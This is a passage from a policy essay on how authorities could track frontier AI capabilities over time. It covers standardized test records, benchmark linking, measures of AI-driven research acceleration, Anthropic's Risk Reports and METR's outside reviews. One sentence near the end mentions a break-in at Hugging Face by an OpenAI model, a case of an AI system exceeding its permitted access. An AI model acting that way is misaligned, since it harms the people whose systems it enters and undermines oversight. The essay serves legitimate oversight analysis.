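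An authority can require developers to answer that question before they run the test. Each verdict should include the results for both groups, the confidence interval and the result that would have reversed the decision. In the invented case, the developer could report that novices scored 52 with the model and 10 with internet search, that the interval for the uplift was 34 to 50 points, and that it would have applied strict safeguards at a score of 60. An official would then know that the model was 8 points below the threshold and that another 17-point increase, like the one since spring, would put the next model above it.

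## Report capability levels so they can be compared over time

Both groups' scores and the distance to the threshold show an official how capable one model is. To see whether a developer's models are getting closer to the threshold, the official needs the same figures for earlier and later models, and needs to know that those figures measure the same thing. Developers' reports rarely allow this comparison.

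### Why a pile of reports is not a series

A developer may change its tests, elicitation, tools, safeguards or threshold from one report to the next, so its results may not be comparable. In the earlier example, novices' scores rose by 17 points between spring and autumn. If the developer had also given the autumn novices a search tool that alone raised scores by 10 points, the better model would account for only 7. If it had left safeguards on in the autumn but not in the spring, refusals could have hidden part of a larger rise.

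The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace apart from one jump, at Mythos. That reading does not hold up once the company's internal models are added.

Even a well-founded revision to a measure can make new results incomparable with earlier ones. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This scale can cover very different models, from GPT-2 at about two seconds to GPT-5 at around three hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

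Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR added longer ones. It also removed some flawed tasks. METR had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new version, put the current pace at about tenfold a year. Newer models probably explain some of the difference and the new tasks may explain some, but the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

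### A record with the same fields every time

An authority could avoid most of these problems by requiring a separate record for each model and test.

| Field | What the developer states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version tested and the date of the result | The developer tests one version and releases another |
| Status | Internal or released, and since when | Internal models drop out of the series |
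| Test version | A version number, and a hash of the tasks and scoring rules | A harder test looks like a weaker model |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, further training and any help given to participants | Extra effort looks like extra ability |
| Compute | The limit on computing per attempt, and the number of attempts | A model with 100 tries looks better than one with a single try |
| Result | The score, the comparison group's score and a 95% interval | Chance looks like a trend |
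| Safeguards | Which refusals and filters were on during the test | A refusal looks like inability |
| Threshold in force | Its exact wording and the date it took effect | A raised threshold looks like a safer model |
| Distance | The gap to the current threshold and to the first one in the series | Two verdicts of "low risk" hide a steady approach |

The next table shows three successive records for the developer in the earlier example. All the numbers are invented.

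| Field | Spring | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Model A, 20 March | Model B, 1 October | Model C, 15 January |
| Status | Released in April | Released on 1 October | Internal use since December |
| Test version | 1 | 1 | 2, with harder procedures |
| Elicitation | Four hours' training per novice, no extra tools | Same | Same |
| Compute | Up to 2 million tokens (pieces of text) per novice | Same | Same |
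| Score (95% interval) | 35 (29–41) | 52 (46–58) | 44 (38–50) |
| Score with internet search only | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Safeguards | Off | Off | Off |
| Threshold in force | 40 | 60, since 1 October | 60, set for version 1 |
| Distance to it | 5 below | 8 below | Unknown |
| Distance to the spring threshold | 5 below | 12 above | Unknown |

The spring interval reaches 41, so Model A may already have been over the threshold of 40 when the developer released it. A report that stated only "below threshold" would have hidden that possibility. The last row also includes the old threshold, even though the developer has replaced it.

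The developer changed the test, so the 8-point drop in the winter score isn't necessarily good news. Nobody can tell from these records whether Model C is weaker than Model B or much stronger.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Developers have to replace tests when models reach the top of them, which can happen very fast. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. When it launched the top tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had by then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. The later score is for a revised version of the tier, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. A law that had named this tier as its measure at launch would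 have needed a new measure within 14 months.

Tests of AI research ability have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded on about 20% of a benchmark for reproducing research results in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. It also reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview worked for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November 2026, METR researchers warned in the full title of an update that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

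A developer can keep the series going if it introduces the new test before the old one saturates and runs both on the same models. Suppose the developer in the example goes back and runs version 2 with Models A and B. Novices score 17 with Model A and 27 with Model B, compared with 35 and 52 on version 1. A straight line through these two pairs converts new scores into old ones:

- slope = (52 − 35) ÷ (27 − 17) = 1.7
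- constant = 35 − 1.7 × 17 = 6.1
- Model C on the old scale = 1.7 × 44 + 6.1 = 80.9

The winter model's score has therefore risen by about 29 points on the old scale, not fallen by 8, and is 21 points above the threshold. The developer hasn't broken its rule, because the rule applies only to releases, but the authority now knows about the model before anyone proposes to release it.

The developer has to convert the threshold as well. A score of 60 on version 1 corresponds to (60 − 6.1) ÷ 1.7, or about 32, on version 2. If the developer kept the threshold at 60 for the new test, a redline would show no change in the number, but the limit would have risen to about 108 on the old scale, beyond the highest possible score.

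With more than two shared models, the usual simple method sets the slope to the standard deviation of their old scores divided by that of their new ones. The constant is the average old score minus the slope times the average new score. Using more models also makes the link much more reliable. If Model B had scored 25 on version 2 instead of 27, the two-model calculation would put Model C at 92, and if it had scored 29, at 73. All three answers are above 60, so the conclusion holds, but the exact figure is unreliable. An authority should ask for at least four shared models, including one near the threshold, and an error range for the link.

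Developers would have to keep old models available for this. Rerunning an automated test on them costs little, but a trial needs new participants for each model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, but both groups worked under the same conditions, so the comparison did not rely on an old score.

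### The statistical version

A straight line works badly near the ends of a test, where scores bunch up. It is also awkward when dozens of models have each taken a different selection of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by fitting one curve for each test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model has the same C on every test, and a test has the same D and a for every model. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' results connect their tests.

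The next table uses invented values, with a set to 0.1, to show how the same difference in capability appears on three tests.

| Difficulty of the test | Model with capability 150 | Model with capability 154 | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 1.5 points |
| 140 | 73.1% | 80.2% | 7.1 points |
| 160 | 26.9% | 35.4% | 8.5 points |

The stronger model seems barely better on the easiest test, which is why a series that relies on a saturated test appears to level off. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so whoever runs the index has to set both, for example by assigning values to two well-known models.

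These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a later model that scored two points higher might not be more capable.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which each extra unit always represents the same increase, as a degree Celsius does. An extra point on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. If this is right, officials can use a linked index to rank models or to see whether one has passed a fixed point, but they should be much more careful with claims that progress has doubled.

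An index of general ability would also be a poor guide to a particular risk. A model could improve greatly at virology while its average score across mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed. An authority should therefore apply the method separately to tests of each risk.

### Measures of AI doing AI research

Developers now publish more about how much AI contributes to AI research than about most other dangerous capabilities. The concern is that models could accelerate their own development so much that safeguards can't keep up. Three leading companies have published measures of progress, but they measure different things.

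OpenAI reports how often its coding agents complete tasks researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents finished 23% without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, says that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded in the months to July, and that the assessment excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

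Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development its Claude models lead, meaning that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously.

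Google DeepMind tracks its models' scores on an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that the index had risen at a steady rate and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An index of model ability can't show which account is right, because it doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the improvement.

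No one can convert OpenAI's 46% into Anthropic's 26% either, because the percentages have different denominators. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 research tasks of equal size.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI agents | 20 | 80 |
| Tasks agents complete unaided | 10 | 32 |
| Share of delegated tasks completed unaided | 50% | 40% |
| Share of all tasks completed unaided | 10% | 32% |

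Company A looks more automated on a measure like OpenAI's, while Company B looks more automated on a measure closer to Anthropic's. The second measure does not exactly match Anthropic's, because AI can lead a task that a person supervises throughout.

Each series can also change for reasons unrelated to the agents' ability. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a company's tasks went from an even split between these two kinds to three-quarters monitoring, the average would rise from 52% to 65.5% without the agents improving at either. OpenAI says longer and higher-level work is becoming more common among the tasks its researchers delegate, which could lower the average even as agents get better.

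Anthropic's figure depends on a Claude grader, and a newer grader might rate the same work differently. Both companies could keep a fixed sample of old tasks, have the old and new graders rate all of them whenever the grader changes, and report how far the ratings differ.

Productivity gains are also hard to convert into a pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed, which would mean about fortyfold. Redwood guessed that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, an authority shouldn't accept a productivity figure as a measure of how fast models are improving.

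### How close Anthropic came to doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to see or expect progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

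The meaning of "twice" depends on the baseline. Version 3.0 used the pace of 2018–2024, while version 3.4 compares progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. On that index, the later pace was already almost double the earlier one, and doubling it again would mean nearly four times the earlier pace. A record that gave the threshold only as "double" would leave out which pace was being doubled.

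Anthropic's public August report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that it was plausible the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but a public record with a field for the distance to a factor of 2 would have shown how close the estimate was.

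METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. An official could conclude that progress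 had probably accelerated, but couldn't tell whether it had doubled.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports add

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regular public account of one developer's capabilities and safeguards. Unlike a system card, which describes a model at release, a Risk Report covers the company's activities as a whole. It must include every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports.

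In its reports, Anthropic sets out how each kind of harm could happen, the test results and other evidence, the safeguards and the risk that remains. It also states whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold and why the benefits justify the risk. Later reports must describe noteworthy changes in safeguards and must review decisions to use new models internally. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports and observed that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

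The fixed structure makes it easy to find the same subject in successive reports, but the verdicts are harder to compare because they are expressed in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the second report, describes that rating as staying at "low". Either Anthropic had raised the rating between the two reports or the commentator missed the change. A dated record of each verdict would show which happened.

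The second report also shows why authorities need corrections to old records. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. It then took a less favourable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Someone who compared only the headline ratings might think the models had become more dangerous in August, even though part of the problem had existed for most of the previous year. A developer should correct the affected records and keep the original entries visible.

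The two reports don't give capability measurements that can be compared over time either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The warning is candid, but it leaves the official without a measurement when one matters most.

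### Fixed dates or triggers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is complete as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it promises an analysis within 30 days of that determination.

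Fixed dates stop a company from choosing a flattering moment to report and give analysts regular points to compare. A developer with nothing new must also say so, which makes silence informative. But a lot can change between reports. The August report covered models as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

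Triggers are faster, but someone has to decide whether a trigger has been met, and under Anthropic's policy Anthropic decides. If no analysis appears, an outsider can't tell whether the company has no such model or has one that it judged not significant enough.

The best schedule uses both, and the series can help set the interval. In the example, scores were rising by almost 3 points a month, so the next model could gain the 8 points needed to reach the threshold in under three months, and a six-monthly report would arrive too late.

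An authority could require records every three months, and every month once a model is within three months' expected progress of a threshold. Developers could include the three-monthly records in California's quarterly summaries on internal use, which would avoid adding a new filing date. The authority could also compare the records over time with the forecasts EU signatories must make about when they will reach higher risk tiers.

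The triggers should depend on events that an inspector could verify later:

- the developer starts using a new model internally for large-scale autonomous research
- a new model beats the last reported one by more than the margin of error on any test in the series
- the upper end of a result's interval reaches a threshold
- the developer changes a test, a threshold or the safeguards for a model already in the series

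A short record should be due within a week of any of these events, with fuller analysis in the next regular report. Because monthly laboratory trials may be impractical, developers could run automated tests for the frequent records and repeat the full trial once a year, or sooner if the automated scores rose sharply.

### Common tests or developers' own

If every developer ran the same tests, an authority could compare companies as well as follow each one over time. Companies would also find it harder to drop a test when the results became uncomfortable. But companies may be tempted to train their models for a well-known test, and leaked questions can make scores meaningless. A public body may also take longer than a developer to replace a saturated test.

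Developers can design better tests for their own products and safeguards, and change them quickly, but their scores are harder to trust in comparisons. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would make its in-house ECI scores higher than Epoch AI's independent ones. OpenAI's November post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), includes an "OpenAI ECI", so two companies now have their own versions of the index. Their scores are comparable only if both versions use enough of the same tests.

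In METR's work at Anthropic, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An authority with only Anthropic's data would not have seen this discrepancy.

Governments can build their own series of capability measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023 and published its first public analysis of the trends in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An institute like this could keep a small set of tests for each serious risk, hold the questions secret and run the same tests on every developer's leading models, including internal ones. Developers would continue to report their own tests.

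The common tests would then connect the developers' separate scales, as shared tests do in Epoch AI's index. The institute should replace the tasks in these tests gradually. If it changed a quarter of them each year, the rest would link one year's results to the next. A company that had trained for the old tasks would probably do noticeably worse on the new ones.

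## Check the developer's account and protect sensitive details

All the records described so far come from the developer. In the earlier example, the official relies solely on the company's report that novices scored 52 with the autumn model. If staff had left a filter on by mistake, or dropped two participants who did unusually well, the record would not show it. To detect such problems, someone outside the company has to examine the underlying material, some of which could help an attacker or a competitor.

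METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said about automated research and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reader who had only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have noticed the error. METR also thought the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to show much about the overall risk. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in the report.

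### Trust but verify

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required third-party audits of frontier developers, according to Lawfare. He then convened researchers and policy experts, who proposed a different approach, "trust but verify," in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, as they now do under SB 53, and others would check what they disclosed.

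The group did not think disclosure was enough by itself. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy organization ARI, quotes the group's warning that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even though contrary evidence was available. The group concluded that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary".

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers' accounts than on verifying them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that the act requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. ARI expects that, without required verification, officials will be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

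In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that to make the approach work, California must strengthen its supply of evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect early choices, such as how detailed frameworks have to be, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

Independent experts may be hard to find. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. An authority will often have to rely on people who have worked for the companies or may soon join them, so it needs rules on conflicts of interest from the start.

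### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | What a model could do in the government's own test on a given date | Whether the developer follows its framework, or what an untested model can do |
| Outside review | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion | Anything that depends on material the reviewer did not see |
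| Retained records | What the developer did and knew at the time | Whether its test was a good one |
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer did what its framework promises | Whether the promises are strong enough |
| Employee reports | Where practice differs from the documents | That all is well when nobody reports |

These checks work best together. A government laboratory could check the autumn score of 52 by repeating the trial, but that would take months. An inspector with the original participant records could find the two missing novices in a few days, but would not learn whether a better trial would have produced a higher score. Neither check would reveal that managers had told staff to stop testing once the result was low enough, but an employee might.

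### Government testing depends on permission

Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal right to receive the models it tests. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. The news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

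A month later, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but had now reversed that decision. The request may explain Anthropic's refusal in September, but neither article establishes a connection.

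British officials had to wait for a company and a foreign government to agree, and a refusal at the wrong moment can leave an important gap in a series of capability scores. Suppose the institute had tested the spring model in the example, which scored 35, and the winter model, which scored the equivalent of about 81, but had not received the autumn model. It would know that scores had passed the threshold of 60, but not whether the first model to pass it was the autumn model, which the public was already using, or the internal winter model.

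The EU has a firmer basis for testing because the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model. Those powers are useful only if the AI Office has people who can run the tests, or can hire them quickly.

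Lawmakers elsewhere could at least make refusals visible. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Lawmakers could extend this requirement to cover government testing, so that each report named the government bodies that had received the model, the dates of their access and the safeguards that were on. Developers would also have to report if they had not offered the model to anyone.

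### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside review has gone furthest at Anthropic. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of an internal critique of the company's report on sabotage risk, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds. METR also asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" of the factual assumptions its review would depend on. An authority could easily copy this method, which replaces vague reassurance with specific statements that can later prove false. METR could not publish the answers at the time.

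On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

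Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It linked the announcement to the September White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As the METR arrangement shows, such a pledge leaves open what evaluators may see, what they may publish and who can end their access.

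METR reviews published a few weeks apart show why those terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, while METR's two November reviews drew on much greater access.

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | Only the internal Risk Report | Could veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
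| Review of automated research risks, 5 November | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

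The review with the weakest legal protection was published without redactions, while the assessment with the best access had most of its key evidence redacted. Jurkovic and colleagues described their unredacted review as relatively lightweight, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to hide. An authority therefore shouldn't take a lack of redactions as a sign of openness, because the reviewer may have seen very little.

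Anthropic told METR that the redactions in the acceleration assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether a finding depended heavily on hidden evidence. It published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Any law on outside review should give reviewers the same right to disclose, because it lets readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

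Outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, a figure that Brinsa notes was subjective and very uncertain. The cause matters for policy because AI may lead to further speed-ups in a way that hiring may not. But outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to separate the effects of AI and hiring. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

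Anthropic refused to give the unredacted report or the omitted information to a House of Commons committee, whose chair had written to the company on 27 November. In the reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White described the information as highly commercially sensitive but did not explain why the committee could not have read it in confidence.

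METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews without using the unreleased models itself, though Brinsa reports that METR had not asked to use them. So the assessment can show whether Anthropic's data support its claims about acceleration, but it doesn't independently measure what those models can do.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and thinks the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from internal use. A shared exercise is useful to an authority mainly because one reviewer examines several companies over the same period.

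### Can a reviewer be independent of its host?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

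METR called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, and in November it found that the company might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This counts against the suspicion that METR will endorse whatever it is shown, but it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a major release. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess, but it chooses the evaluators.

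Legislation could fix some of this by letting an authority approve reviewers, require a developer to give reasons before ending a review early, and receive the unredacted report directly from the reviewer. Staffing is harder to fix because few people have the necessary skills. In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

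In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks that the field needs far more concrete evidence before it turns to verification, and that reviewers should act like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and publishing as much of their evidence as they can.

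Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it. Competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry can contribute, and they don't profit from faster development as company staff do. Readers can also judge how well the reviewer did, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra concedes that perfect openness is impossible. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in by an OpenAI model, it described its methods but didn't release its prompts or code.

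A claim like "the risk is very low" is hard to audit, but the records proposed earlier are easier to check. For example, a reviewer can use the participants' files to check whether "novices scored 52 with this model and 10 with internet search, under these conditions." Requiring precise records is therefore part of verification, even before anyone inspects them.

### Records, audits and employees

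If a developer destroys the files behind a result, nobody can check it later. SB 53 requires developers to keep information for five years only if they have redacted it from a published document. A company that publishes a one-line summary of a trial without redactions has no duty under that provision to keep the trial's data.

A better rule would cover the material behind every published result: the model version, the instructions to participants, their answers, the scores and any exclusions with reasons. The developer could send the authority a hash of these files on the day the test ended, so that officials could check years later that the files had not changed. The developer should keep the files for as long as the result remains part of a capability series, since a five-year limit would eventually allow the earliest ones to be deleted.

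Audits check whether the developer kept its promises. Illinois will require them from 2028. California still lets companies decide whether to have them, but in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills that lay the groundwork. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. OpenAI said it would prefer federal assessment requirements but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

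An auditor needs a standard to audit against, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive. For a safety framework, much of that standard is the company's own text. An auditor can easily check whether a company kept a promise to test a model before release, but will have to accept almost anything if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as running their own tests. They are excused if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could become common while there are so few evaluators.

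Employees can report information that no document contains. SB 53 protects staff who report certain dangers or violations to the authorities if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher on another team who sees a test abandoned may not be covered, so drafters who want reports about capability results should protect anyone who works on or with the models. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services can pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

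An employee may also be wrong or see only part of a decision, so officials can treat a report as a reason to ask for particular records. If a company has 50 safety staff and no reports in a year, the staff may have had nothing to report, or they may be afraid to speak.

### What the law lets developers withhold

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for redacting allows.

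That description could be very thin. In the earlier example, where a hidden paragraph limited the safety rule to public release, the company might write "details of safeguards, withheld for cybersecurity". The company doesn't need approval for the redaction or have to send the full text to any agency. The Attorney General would presumably have to open an investigation to see it. Drafters should require developers to file the unredacted text with the authority and forbid them to redact a commitment's scope, trigger or consequence from the public version. These details rarely help an attacker, and readers need them to know what the company has promised.

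The state must keep some documents secret too. Critical incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must also let only staff with "a specific need to know" see the summaries. This protects the companies, but a narrow reading of the rule could make analysis harder. Someone comparing developers' filings needs to see all of them, so the office should decide in advance that tracking trends counts as a need to know.

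The EU relies more on confidential filing. The AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain and secure it against theft. Under the code, a signatory's public summary can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. When a signatory must publish a summary of a model report, it must at least describe its safeguards and the results of its risk assessment in general terms.

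### Three levels of disclosure

Authorities can set levels of confidentiality between publishing everything and trusting a single official. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Three levels could be enough for a law.

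| Level | Who can see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Framework text, lists of changes and reasons, thresholds, scores with their intervals, names of reviewers, descriptions of redactions |
| Authority only | Named officials, and reviewers they appoint | Unredacted frameworks, results for unreleased models, internal procedures, security assessments |
| Cleared reviewers only | A few specialists, on secure systems | Test questions, dangerous model answers, training methods, direct access to models without safeguards |

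Developers would often have to split one piece of evidence between levels of access. In the example, the company would publish the scores of 52 and 10 and the threshold of 60, so the public could follow the trend. The authority would also receive the participant records with any dangerous passages removed. Only cleared reviewers would see what the model told the novices about the laboratory procedure.

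The authority should assign an access level to each category of information, because developers left to choose will tend towards secrecy. A developer would need the authority's agreement to move information to a more restricted level, and would have to announce the move. Otherwise it could hide a worrying data series from the public just as the series approached a threshold.

Cleared reviewers must be able to report their findings to the authority. If they find that a model has passed a threshold, the authority needs to know, even when it can't receive the transcript that proves it. The reviewers could state their conclusion, their confidence in it and how much the conclusion depends on restricted evidence, as METR did in November.

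### How much should be public

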